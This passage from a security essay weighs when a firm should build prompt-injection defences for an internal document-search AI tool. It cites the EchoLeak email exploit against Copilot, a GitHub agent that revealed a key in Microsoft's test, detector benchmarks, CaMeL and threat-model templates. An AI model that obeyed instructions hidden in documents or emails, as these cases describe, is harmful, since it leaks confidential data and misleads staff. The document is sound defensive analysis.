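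People who favour waiting can fairly answer that Ray is a poor example of a conditional threat. So many people installed the software that some were bound to put it on an open network, which means the threat already applied to Ray's users as a group. That answer works for a firm that controls every copy of its tool, but it would not help the example firm if it sold the tool to other manufacturers.

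### A code reviewer for trusted authors

Language-model tools come with similar written conditions. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, programmers propose changes through pull requests, which other people review before accepting. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* announced a GitHub action, a small program that runs automatically. It has a model check each pull request for security flaws and post comments. In the action's code repository, Anthropic warns that the action is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests.

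That limit is reasonable for a company whose own staff write all its code, but the announcement doesn't mention it. It describes the action as "automatically analyzing every pull request when it's opened". A developer who read only the announcement could easily install the action on a public project, where anyone with an account can open a pull request. The limit also rules out one of the most tempting uses, because maintainers gain most from an automatic security review when they don't know the author.

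The condition can also become false later. Suppose a firm installs the action on a private project, then makes the project public two years later to attract outside contributors. Strangers can now get text into the model's input, although nobody has changed the action or its settings. The person who made the project public may not know the action is there.

### When an agent reads strangers' text and holds secrets

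In June 2026, Microsoft published an analysis of GitHub workflows that include AI agents. A workflow is a series of automated steps, such as testing code and publishing it, and it often holds passwords and keys for other services. Strangers have long been able to post bug reports and comments on public projects, but those posts had little influence over workflows that only ran fixed steps. When an agent reads the posts and decides what to do next, the people who wrote them may be able to obtain the workflow's passwords and keys.

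Microsoft's main example is Claude Code Action, a more general Anthropic product than the security reviewer. Anthropic had foreseen the danger of letting people without permission to change the code trigger the agent. When the settings allow this, the action detects the wider scope and automatically hides secrets from the commands the agent runs. But this control did not cover a separate tool that the agent used to read files, and Microsoft showed in its own test environment that the agent could reveal a key. Anthropic closed the gap on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

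Noticing a change is therefore necessary but not enough, because the control must also cover every route the change opens. The key came from Microsoft's test, so the case does not show how often real projects lose secrets this way. However, Microsoft had seen prompt injection attempts in public projects that used agents from several vendors. GMO Flatt Security raises a related problem in its research on Claude Code's GitHub workflows. The default permissions make the agent easy to set up but become risky once a workflow processes untrusted text.

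### An inbox that outsiders can write to

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider's email could cause the assistant to disclose internal information, even if the employee clicked nothing. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper named after the flaw, calls it the first prompt injection of this kind in a production system.

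The assistant had permission checks to ensure that employees could reach only their own material. Those checks did not stop outsiders from adding to that material, and anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in the inbox. Before the assistant arrived, a stranger's email could influence only the person who read it, but afterwards it could also influence a program with access to much of what that person could open.

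Copilot could read external email by default. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page says this default probably left many organisations at risk, although they could have set Copilot to ignore it. Few would have thought to, because an employee's mailbox feels like internal data.

Nobody appears to have lost anything to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected its customers, and a copy of the official record at GCVE (2025) lists its exploitation as "none", in an assessment dated three days after publication. The case is evidence that a large company can overlook an attack path, but it doesn't show how often attackers use one. It also suggests that repairs can be slow, since Microsoft took five months to resolve the problem fully, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*.

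In both the GitHub workflows and Copilot, strangers could write to the place long before a model read it. Once the model was added, that permission also let them put text in front of it. The permissions on the folder that holds the example firm's manuals may have been set years ago by someone thinking about tidiness or accidental deletion, but they now determine who can put text in front of a language model.

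### Testing whether a corpus is trusted

To test its claim that the corpus is trusted, the firm can list everyone who can cause text to enter the index. That includes whoever wrote a document's contents, who may not be the person who saved it. Microsoft similarly advises GitHub users to name every place an agent reads from and to treat everything it reads there as untrusted input.

To make the list, someone at the firm would:

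1. Write down every folder, mailbox, database and website from which the tool takes text.
2. Find every person and program that can add to or change each one, including scheduled imports.
3. Ask where those people and programs get their text, and keep asking until the answer is the name of an author.
4. Decide whether the firm would let each author type directly into the tool's prompt.

If the firm would refuse any of them, the corpus is not trusted, and hidden instructions can already reach the tool through it. Much of this would not appear in a list of write permissions.

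| How the text gets in | Who the permissions list shows | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| A technical writer types a new section | The writer | The writer |
| A writer pastes a paragraph from a website | The writer | Anyone who can edit that website |
| An engineer saves a forwarded email as a service note | The engineer | Possibly a customer |
| A buyer drops a data sheet into the manuals folder | The buyer | A supplier |
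| An intruder uses a stolen staff password | The employee whose password it was | The intruder |

People can easily underestimate the risk from pasted text and forwarded mail because an employee has handled them. The employee has usually checked that the content is useful, but has not looked for instructions aimed at a model. A document can also contain text that does not appear on screen.

A stolen password should not be enough to fail the test, because any employee's account could be compromised and no corpus would pass. An intruder with a staff login can also open the manuals directly, and so gains little from the tool while it only searches. The firm can reasonably record this path as unlikely and accept the remaining risk, then review the decision if the tool becomes able to do things that an ordinary account cannot.

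The firm should also check some documents, because people forget what they have pasted. It could pick 50 of the 3,000 manuals at random and trace where their text came from. If even one paragraph came from outside, the claim that staff wrote everything is false. Finding no outside text would be much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because if about 6% of the manuals (more than 170) contained some, a sample of 50 would still miss all of them roughly one time in 20.

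The list also goes out of date as soon as somebody connects a new folder. The firm can find out in an afternoon whether the corpus is trusted today, but not whether anyone will notice when that changes.

### What nobody has counted

All these cases became public because something went wrong or a researcher found a way to make it go wrong. Security firms have good reason to report a campaign of attacks on exposed servers, but no reason to write about a cluster that sat behind a firewall for five years, or a team that remembered to remove the code reviewer before opening its project to the public. Counting only published failures would make deferring controls look worse than it is, perhaps much worse.

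There are probably many successes. For example, Red Hat sells a platform that applies Ray's recommended network restrictions by default, so its customers may meet the condition without reading it. Nobody seems to have counted how many people run Ray on such a platform.

To measure how often people miss a scope change, researchers would need to choose the deferred controls before knowing what happened to them. They could collect several hundred threat models that leave out a control as long as a stated condition holds, then return after two or three years and compare the recorded scope with the actual one. Where a condition had become false, they would check whether anyone had reassessed the control before the change went live and, if nobody had, whether the change led to a loss. The break-even calculation needs the rate of missed changes and the rate at which they lead to losses, and published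 incidents don't provide either.

The study would have to be fairly large. If researchers observed 100 changes and found that people had missed 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. If the condition for deferring a control ever failed in only three in ten cases, researchers would have to follow about 330 deferred controls to observe 100 changes.

Anyscale may have partial data on how many Ray clusters are exposed. After the first reports of attacks, it released a program that tests whether a cluster's ports can be reached from outside, and said it might use the results to learn how common misconfigured clusters still were. Those results would be useful, but they would leave out users who never ran the program, who are probably the most likely to be exposed. The program can also miss open ports, and an open port may still require a login.

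Until someone does such a study, a firm's own history is a better guide than the published cases. The example firm could look at the last ten times someone connected a new data source to its internal software or added a function to it, and check whether the people responsible for security knew about each change beforehand. Ten cases would give only a rough figure, but if those people knew about only four, the firm has little reason to expect them to hear about the supplier documents in advance.

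## Whether a control built early would work, and what it costs meanwhile

If a firm doesn't notice that its tool's scope has changed, a control it built early helps only if the control still works against the attackers of that time and with the model and documents then in use.

Besides detectors, the firm could use a model trained to favour instructions over data, mark untrusted text, or adopt the deterministic controls David C prefers. Some of these controls would become outdated much sooner than others.

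### Detectors from different years

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) used three tests to evaluate fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026. Two of the tests, AgentDojo and τ-bench, imitate the records an agent reads while it works, such as calendar entries and product listings. The third, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and code. A detector can catch every attack by flagging everything, so Liu set each detector to flag 1% of the harmless text and counted the attacks it caught.

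| Detector | Released | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| TestSavant-L | 2024 | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2025 | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 2026 | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

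None of the six detectors from 2023 and 2024 caught more than about 30% of the attacks on either agent test. A firm that installed one of them in 2024, in case supplier documents arrived later, would want to replace it now.

Buying the newest detector isn't a safe rule either, because a detector's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and near the bottom on AgentDojo. Liu found that its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. Training on those instructions did not help PIGuard catch them when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. It caught 52.1% of the τ-bench records containing them and 55.8% of the records containing instructions that were not in its training data.

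Liu therefore advises teams to choose a detector trained on inputs like the ones it will screen and to test it on their own data. The example firm cannot do this for supplier documents it does not have. Published detectors have also failed against attackers who adapt to them, so even the best figures in the table are upper bounds.

### False alarms while nobody can attack

At 500 queries a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them blocks five legitimate questions daily, or 1,250 over 250 working days. No outsider can reach the tool, so the firm gets almost nothing in return.

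The number rises if the detector screens passages instead of questions. With five passages per question and a 1% false-alarm rate on each, about 24 questions a day would trigger an alarm if the alarms were independent. They would not be independent, because the same passage would trigger the detector every time. Staff who service one machine might therefore rarely get an answer, while other staff noticed no problem.

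At their normal settings, Liu's detectors flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of harmless agent records. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. ProtectAI v2 flagged only about 1% of business emails but 30% of the harmless AgentDojo records and 67% of those in τ-bench, so a low false-alarm rate on ordinary prose doesn't guarantee a low rate on agent records.

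Technical manuals are probably prone to false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports a 5.7% false-alarm rate on harmless retrieved passages, mostly where documentation contained language resembling instructions. At that rate, a control would needlessly scrutinize or filter about 28 of the firm's questions a day. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. One model, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, although another flagged none.

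*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports better results. No detector with at least four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) raised a false alarm on 125 harmless queries, 50 of them deliberately difficult. But a sample this small is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 2.9%, which would block about 14 of the firm's questions a day.

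Developers also struggle to reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes six rounds of adding training data to one guard model. The changes repeatedly made the model either catch more disguised harmful requests and block more disguised harmless ones, or do less of both. It ended with a false-alarm rate of 26.8% across a set of tests, some designed to provoke false alarms.

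A detector also adds delay, because another model has to read the text, but at this volume the delay probably matters less than the false alarms. If screening took a fifth of a second, staff would wait an extra 100 seconds a day in total, whereas they would lose 50 minutes if each of five blocked questions sent someone to search the manuals by hand for ten minutes. The actual delay depends on the detector's size, the length of the passage and the firm's hardware, so the firm would have to time a detector on its own machines. The detectors in Liu's study had between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, while the two general-purpose models it tried as judges had seven or eight billion.

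Fifty minutes a day comes to about 26 eight-hour days a year. The earlier break-even calculation for supplier documents allowed six days a year for keeping the control in place. If the control were a detector with this false-alarm rate, building it now would take about 43 days instead of 17. Building early would then be the better choice only if the chance of missing the change and suffering the loss exceeded about 64%, instead of 21%.

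The firm could use a detector with less disruption by scanning the manuals once, when it indexes them. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of 3,000 manuals, someone would have to check 30, but no employee's question would be blocked. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) suggest such screening for a shop's chatbot that answers from internal documents. They consider the risk of injection there low, partly because the company could presumably find the employee responsible, but think screening may make sense if the collection is too large to check by hand. Such a scan addresses the disgruntled employee, a threat the firm already faces.

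### Training and marking depend on the model

The company that develops a model trains it to resist injected instructions. The example firm cannot build that protection early, and it loses protection if it switches to a less resistant model.

A team that waits may get a model that better resists attacks without having to build anything. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, planted instructions in simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Without added protection, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against the newer Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn against reading the zero as immunity, because larger tests have found attacks that work against every leading model examined. A low rate can also mean that a model is too weak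 to carry out the attacker's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite followed only 2.1% of the attacks, but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) collected 11,035 cases in which models followed an injected instruction on a web page. In 74% of them, the same model correctly flagged the page when asked only to classify it. A separate check could therefore catch attacks that a model's training fails to stop, though the firm would have to accept the check's false alarms.

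The firm can mark outside text itself. David C notes that Microsoft found marking can make injection harder, and that even putting external text inside XML tags (paired labels around a passage) can help. A developer can add tags in minutes if the tool assembles its prompts in one place. The firm gains little by adding them early, since models may respond to the tags differently and someone would have to test them again after each change of model.

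The firm does need to know which text to mark, and that information stays useful. It can also help a detector. Sheltron, one of the detectors Liu tested, accepts a label for the type of source. When Liu correctly labelled harmless τ-bench records as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Source labels stored today could therefore help future detectors.

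### Limits outside the model

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) provides some evidence that deterministic controls keep working when the model changes. It studies *typed gates*, which decide whether to allow an action by reading only the proposed action and structured fields, such as a risk score and its source, and never free text. In one test, hostile text raised the rate of unsafe actions from 18.7% to 33.3% when the model acted alone. A prompt written to make the model more robust left the rate at 33.3%. With a typed gate, the rate was zero with or without the hostile text.

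They also had four models, with 7 to 36 billion parameters, propose actions in finance and system monitoring. Without a gate, between 8.7% and 63.9% of the allowed actions were unsafe, depending on the model and the task. In finance, the largest model had the highest rate, 47.4%. Their gate, CAGE, allowed no unsafe actions from any of the four. A firm that used a gate like this could change models without rebuilding the gate.

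The comparison with models acting as judges needs more care because it uses records that look safe as they stand but may be unsafe if the source label is out of date and the score is slightly wrong.

| Check | Share of these cases allowed |
|---|---|
| Exact typed rule applied to the record as it stands | 100% |
| Model judge, 32 billion parameters | 92% |
| The same judge, told which errors to consider | 44% on average, from none to all depending on the wording |
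| Model judge, 36 billion parameters | 26% |
| The larger judge, told which errors to consider | 14% on average, up to 61% |
| CAGE, which checks every combination of errors within set limits | 0% |

Delattre and colleagues chose the cases so that a correct check of the record as it stands would fail, and the simple typed rule did worse than any judge. The test therefore shows that a gate depends on the accuracy of the fields it reads, but not that ordinary code always beats a model. In the manuals tool, a permission rule will fail if a supplier's file is labeled as written by staff.

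The gate adds about 10 microseconds to the roughly 2.5 seconds the model takes to write its output. The larger burden is human review. On ordinary traffic, the exact version of CAGE approved 57% of card transactions and 46% of monitoring decisions on its own and left the rest for people to review. The example firm would not have this extra work yet, because its tool takes no actions and an empty gate would have nothing to refuse.

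### Rules that try to recognise attacks

Rules enforced in code can also become outdated. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) wrote rules to recognise dangerous commands in cloud systems and tested them on commands not used in writing them. Adding more rules raised accuracy only from 48% to 56%, while four model judges reached about 84% to 85%. The extra rules made no difference for actions involving databases, because an ordinary export and a theft can use the same command. Yang worked alone and used collected examples rather than live traffic, but the explanation for the failure is convincing.

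These rules run in ordinary code, but like detectors they depend on a guess about what an attack looks like. A list of forbidden phrases in outgoing email would have the same weakness, which a list of permitted recipients avoids because it does not have to recognise an attack.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that lists of permitted items can go out of date too. Someone often notices an outdated list, whereas an outdated detector lets attacks through unnoticed. If a new colleague is missing from the recipient list, for example, the email fails and somebody complains. The firm would still have to remove people who leave, since nobody complains about a permission that should have ended.

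### Privileges that follow the text

David C repeats the rule that a model's privileges should be reduced to those of whoever supplied its text. This rule should keep working as attacks change, because it depends on who wrote the text and not on what an attack looks like.

Applied strictly, it would stop the manuals tool from answering some questions. Suppose an employee asks whether a supplier's seal fits one of the firm's pumps. The tool needs both the supplier's data sheet and the firm's own manual, but the supplier has no right to read the manual, so the tool would lose access to it once the data sheet entered the prompt.

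The firm could relax the rule for reading while keeping it for actions. The tool could then compare both documents but not send or change anything, and the browser could not fetch images from links in the answer. A hostile supplier might still mislead the employee about the seal, but could not obtain the manual this way. The firm can make the strict rule the default now and decide on exceptions once it knows what people want to ask about supplier documents.

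### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that separates the planning model from the model that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain how it works. In the example firm, an employee might ask the tool to email Maria the tightening torque from a supplier's data sheet.

1. A planning model sees the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the documents. It writes a short program that finds the data sheet, extracts the torque and emails it to Maria.
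2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the data sheet and stores the text where the planning model cannot see it.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the data sheet and returns the torque.
4. The software tracks where each value came from. Before sending the email, it checks the firm's policy, for instance on whether Maria may receive information from that source.

If the data sheet contains a hidden instruction to send the supplier a confidential manual, the second model may try to follow it but cannot send anything. The program has no step for sending the manual, and the planning model never reads the instruction. The supplier can still make the second model return the wrong torque, which Maria would receive.

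CaMeL also makes tools less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 professional tasks, each divided among several cooperating agents. Applying CaMeL to every agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent, so a tool with only one might lose less. Developers have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any output. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, because writing a program usually takes more text than choosing a tool in the ordinary way.

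CaMeL cut the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2% in the simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had passed untrusted text to another as part of its instructions. Each agent was secure by itself, but the second treated the first as its user and trusted the message. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately. After that, no attack succeeded, but the completion rate in the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

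Even a strong deterministic design can stop protecting a tool when people change how the tool is used. If the firm built CaMeL into the manuals tool and a colleague later fed the tool's answers to the agent that orders parts, the original guarantee would not cover that connection.

The firm has little reason to adopt CaMeL now, because a tool that only searches and displays answers has no actions to plan. Waiting should also reduce the drawbacks of using it. The drop in task completion tends to shrink as models improve, and a firm that adopts the design later can include the separate channels from the start.

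### One reader for each document

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for limiting agents, and CaMeL is an example of one of them. All six aim to make it impossible for untrusted text, once an agent has read it, to trigger a harmful action. Their map-reduce pattern, which gives each document to a separate reader, would suit some questions about supplier documents. If an employee asked which suppliers' seals withstand 200°C, the tool would work like this:

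1. The software gives each supplier's data sheet to a separate run of a model that has no tools.
2. Each run answers only "yes" or "no".
3. Ordinary code rejects any other answer.
4. The code lists the suppliers whose data sheets produced a "yes".

A supplier could hide an instruction in its data sheet that makes the model answer "yes" for an unsuitable seal, but printing a false temperature rating could do the same. The instruction could not change how the tool reads a competitor's data sheet, though it might in an ordinary RAG prompt, where the model reads all the passages together.

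The pattern is less flexible and needs more computing. Forty data sheets need forty model runs, and employees cannot learn from a yes-or-no answer why one seal lasts longer than another. Whether the pattern is worth using depends on what employees will ask, so the firm should wait to decide until it adds the documents.

### Which controls to build now

The firm should now build the controls that depend on facts it already knows, such as who wrote a document and what the tool is allowed to do. It should wait until it plans the change to build those that depend on future attacks, models or questions.

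| Control | What makes it go out of date | Cost while it waits | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and an empty action gate | A new function or connection that bypasses them | Low | Now |
| Source labels | Files that arrive with a wrong label or none | Low | Now |
| Privilege rule for actions | Wrong source labels, or a new way for data to leave | Low while the tool takes no actions | Now, with exceptions decided later |
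| Marking of untrusted text | A new model that responds differently | Very low | At the change, with that model |
| Model trained to resist injection | A switch to a less resistant model | None for the firm | At the change |
| CaMeL or map-reduce | New connections, or questions the design cannot handle | Fewer tasks completed, slower answers | At the change |
| Detector that blocks live questions | New attacks and unfamiliar documents | High if false alarms are common | At the change, tested on the real documents |

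The firm can narrow its choice of detector before installing one. Liu found that a detector's tendency to raise false alarms was fairly consistent across the two agent tests, but its ability to catch attacks was not. The firm could therefore run several detectors on its own manuals today and rule out the ones that flag too many. To find out which of the rest catch attacks in supplier documents, it will need some of those documents. Purchasing could perhaps request a few samples before the project begins.

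## How a threat model records what would change the risk

A firm that defers a control needs a record of when to stop deferring it, and usually keeps that record in the threat model. According to Tufts University, a threat model typically includes "assumptions that can be checked or challenged in the future", along with the threats and the planned responses. When a firm defers a control against a conditional threat, it assumes that the condition has not yet been met.

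Tufts University recommends describing each threat by its attacker, the preconditions the attacker needs, what the attacker does and the consequences. A conditional threat has at least one precondition that is false today. The firm may accept the threat for now, but its reasons hold only while that precondition stays false, so the record should explain how someone will find out when the precondition becomes true.

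### What an entry contains

The table lists ten fields that cover this, filled in for supplier documents. The details of the firm are invented.

| Field | What to write | Entry for supplier documents |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The fact about present use that keeps the threat out | Staff wrote every document in the index |
| Threat it excludes | The attacker, the action and the consequence | A supplier, or someone who has altered a supplier's file, hides an instruction that changes the tool's answers |
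| Why there is no path now | What someone checked, how and when | The indexer reads two folders. On 5 October 2026 a developer traced who can write to them and where those people get their text |
| Residual risk now | What could still go wrong | An employee may have pasted outside text into a manual. A check of 50 manuals found none, but the other 2,950 may contain some |
| Trigger condition | The event, worded so that the review comes first | Before any document not written by staff enters the index |
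| Expected risk after it | What the threat could do once it has a path | The tool recommends an unsafe part and cites a genuine supplier document. If it can also send email, passages from the manuals could leave the firm |
| Control required first | What must work before the change goes live | Source labels on every passage, no actions while supplier text is in the prompt, marking of that text, and a detector if tests on sample files justify one |
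| Owner | One person who can stop the change | Head of technical documentation, with the lead developer as deputy |
| How the change will be seen | The place where the event shows up | The indexer refuses files from unapproved sources and alerts the owner |
| Expiry date | When the acceptance ends if nobody renews it | 30 September 2027 |

The threat model entry needs separate fields for the current risk and the risk after the change. If the firm wrote only "prompt injection: low", a later reader could think the rating covered supplier documents. The field for the missing attack path needs the date and method of the check, so that a reader can tell whether anyone looked for one.

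The entry leaves the choice of detector open, which is what people who favour waiting want. It also makes clear that the firm has not yet built the control, so readers are less likely to assume that the firm is already protected.

The entry for public access has the same fields.

| Field | Entry for public access |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Only staff can put questions to the tool |
| Threat it excludes | Strangers type instructions to the model, extract confidential manuals or flood the tool with requests |
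| Why there is no path now | The server accepts connections only from the internal network, and every user logs in with a staff account. IT tested both from outside on 6 October 2026 |
| Residual risk now | An intruder with a stolen staff login could query the tool, but could already open the same manuals directly |
| Trigger condition | Before anyone without a staff account can put a question to the tool, directly or through another program |
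| Expected risk after it | Attempts at extraction are almost certain. Strangers could read manuals for machines built for one customer, and that customer would bear much of the loss |
| Control required first | A separate index of manuals cleared for the public, searches limited to each user's own rights, a limit on the rate of requests, and a tested filter for abuse |
| Owner | Head of IT operations, with the security manager as deputy |
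| How the change will be seen | A build check fails if the settings open the tool to other networks, and IT tries to reach it from outside every month |
| Expiry date | 30 September 2027, or the day a public version gets a budget, if that comes sooner |

The words "through another program" cover a case that a condition about network access would miss. Suppose the marketing department puts a chatbot on the firm's website that forwards hard questions to the manuals tool. Every connection to the tool still comes from a machine inside the network, but strangers are writing the questions.

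### Wording a condition that someone can see

"Revisit if scope changes" is close to useless as a trigger condition. It doesn't specify which changes count, so a buyer who adds a folder of data sheets has no reason to think it applies. It also allows the review to happen after the change, when hidden instructions may already be in the index. "Before any document not written by staff enters the index" avoids both problems, and software can check the condition when a document is added.

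| Too vague | Usable | Where the change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Revisit if scope changes | Before any document not written by staff enters the index | The indexer's list of sources |
| Review if the tool becomes more powerful | Before the tool can call any function except search | The code through which every call passes |
| Reassess if more people use it | Before anyone without a staff account can put a question to it | The login settings and the list of programs that query the tool |
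| Keep an eye on the model | Before the tool moves to a model version that the team has not tested | The setting that names the model |

Even the better wording is somewhat ambiguous. If an employee writes a manual that includes three pages pasted from a supplier, the manual is arguably still a document written by staff. The firm could add "or containing text from outside", which is closer to its concern, but no program can check that reliably. It may be best to keep the condition that software can enforce and treat pasted text as part of the residual risk.

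Military and business planners have worked on a similar problem. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) presents a method for finding the assumptions behind an organisation's plans. It traces many unwelcome surprises to the failure of an assumption that leaders had "forgotten" they were making or did not expect to fail. Planners using the method choose *signposts*, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption is becoming less safe. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake.

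A signpost can appear months before a trigger condition. For example, the purchasing department might ask suppliers for electronic manuals, or the annual budget might include money for a parts portal. Early notice gives the firm time to build the control. In the earlier break-even example, adding a control late took one developer 15 working days, or three weeks. If the owner first hears of the project when the indexer rejects the files, purchasing has to wait those three weeks, and somebody will probably propose temporarily letting the files in before the control is ready. The firm could ask purchasing to tell the owner when it starts talking to suppliers about documents.

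Assumption-based planning also includes a test for which actions can wait. Planners ask whether a warning that the assumption is failing would come early enough for them to complete the action. If they expect no warning, they ask whether they could act quickly enough after the assumption fails. If the answer is no, they should consider acting now. By this test, the firm can put off its controls on email, but not those on supplier documents while anyone can copy files into the manuals folder. If the indexer refused unapproved files, the firm could put off the supplier-document controls too, because those documents would stay out of the index until the controls were ready.

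### When security guidance calls for another look

Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* is advice from a security consultancy to clients who have just received a threat model. It warns them that the model covers only the risks present at the time of the assessment. For each design change, the consultancy suggests four questions:

- Does the change add a component, such as a service or an outside integration?
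- Does it add a trust zone? (Someone who gains access to one component in a zone implicitly gains access to the others.)
- Does it introduce a new threat actor, such as a new kind of user?
- Does it add a connection between components that crosses from one trust zone to another?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the team updates the model and checks whether a new connection breaks an earlier assumption or lets an actor reach a new part of the system. Someone responsible must do this before the team merges the change. To limit upkeep, Trail of Bits has clients keep only part of the model current while the design is still changing, including the threat actors and the assumptions that matter for security. It also suggests recording why the team accepted a risk.

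A team asking these questions would notice a new connection to a supplier's database, but could easily miss a buyer copying supplier files into the existing folder, because that involves no design change and no code to merge. Even in a design review, people might not think of a supplier as a threat actor, since suppliers have no login.

In its *Threat Modeling HowTo*, the software company GitLab tells staff to revisit a threat model when a feature changes, when its deployment context changes, or when a review finds gaps. The deployment context can change while the feature stays the same, for example when a firm makes a private code project public with an automatic reviewer still installed. GitLab also asks for a separate tracked task for each threat, with a named person and a deadline. Staff can use an AI agent to update a threat model after a change, but they have to check the result. This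 makes updates less work, but somebody still has to notice the change and ask the agent to update the model.

HITRUST, which runs security assessments, requires threat modelling for AI systems when an organisation identifies new AI threats, before it deploys new models, after security incidents, and at least twice a year. These triggers do not include new data sources or new users. The example firm could therefore index its suppliers' documents the day after a review, leave the change unexamined for almost six months, and still meet the requirement.

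*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, comes closer to covering changes of scope. It requires threat modelling to address the risks that arise when someone adds or updates a setting or configuration option at any stage of the system's life. Developers should also treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. ETSI published these provisions as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted them, with the same wording, as a European Standard that December.

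The ETSI standard requires organisations that run an AI system to choose controls in line with their tolerance for risk, weighing several considerations that include the cost of implementation. A firm can therefore analyse a conditional threat, decide that a control is not yet worth its cost, and still follow this part of the standard. ETSI also recommends that developers document a system's intended scope and limitations and suggest how often to review it, which covers some of the fields in the firm's entries.

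The table applies these occasions for review to three changes at the example firm.

| Guidance | The tool connects to a supplier's database | A buyer copies supplier files into the manuals folder | The tool opens to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Review before the merge | Probably no review | Review before the merge |
| GitLab | Review | Review only if someone recognises a new context | Review |
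| ETSI | Review, as a new setting | No review until the next regular one | Review, if somebody changes a setting |
| HITRUST | Review within six months | Review within six months | Review within six months |

None of them reliably catches the copied files at the time, but the regular reviews that HITRUST requires and ETSI recommends would give the firm a later chance to find them.

In 2026, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advised teams to identify which external data an AI system takes in and what trust assumptions it makes about that data. The company treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right, because it is "where trust assumptions quietly accumulate". It also objects to dismissing severe threats as unlikely, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions could happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide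 service. It therefore calls for an explicit response plan for every threat.

The argument about scale is weak for the manuals tool today. At 500 queries a day and 250 working days a year, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in eight years. If a public version received 50,000 queries a day, the same failure would occur about every 20 days. The firm should therefore use the expected traffic to estimate the risk after the change, even if the model and the code stay the same.

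### Accepted risk as a permission with conditions

US federal agencies need a senior official's permission to operate an information system. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, requires that official to record the terms and conditions of use, an end date or a schedule for renewal, and any events that may trigger a review. The official checks continuously that the people running the system follow the terms, and can withdraw permission if they don't.

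An agency with good continuous monitoring can replace the fixed end date with ongoing authorisation. Its acceptance of risk can then follow a schedule, last until a defined event occurs, or combine the two. In each case, the official must acknowledge that the agency still accepts the identified risks. The example firm's entries also combine an event with a date, and its owners have a more limited form of the official's power to accept risk.

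NIST also covers agencies that use a system run by another organisation. The agency's own official accepts the risk of using the system and can set separate events that trigger a review, and the provider must report significant changes. The service department could use a similar arrangement if it feeds the manuals tool's answers into another program. The department would write its own threat model entry, and the tool's owner would agree to warn it before indexing outside documents.

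It is hard to decide which changes are significant. *Significant Changes*, a page from FedRAMP, the US programme for authorising cloud services, quotes NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". That is more precise than "revisit if scope changes", but somebody still has to judge each case, and the person proposing the change has a reason to judge it minor. FedRAMP divides significant changes into three types and lets providers make the routine recurring ones without an official's approval. The page is part of a process that FedRAMP is phasing out.

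A comment on a draft of NIST's framework describes how such a rule can fail. In OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), Walter Houser wrote that NIST had let agencies decide for themselves which changes were significant, and that many had concluded that none ever were, largely to avoid repeating authorisation. He also feared that a definition with examples would lead agencies to delay useful upgrades. This is one commenter's impression from almost 17 years ago, but people do have more reason to decide that a trigger condition has not been met when meeting it would cause more work.

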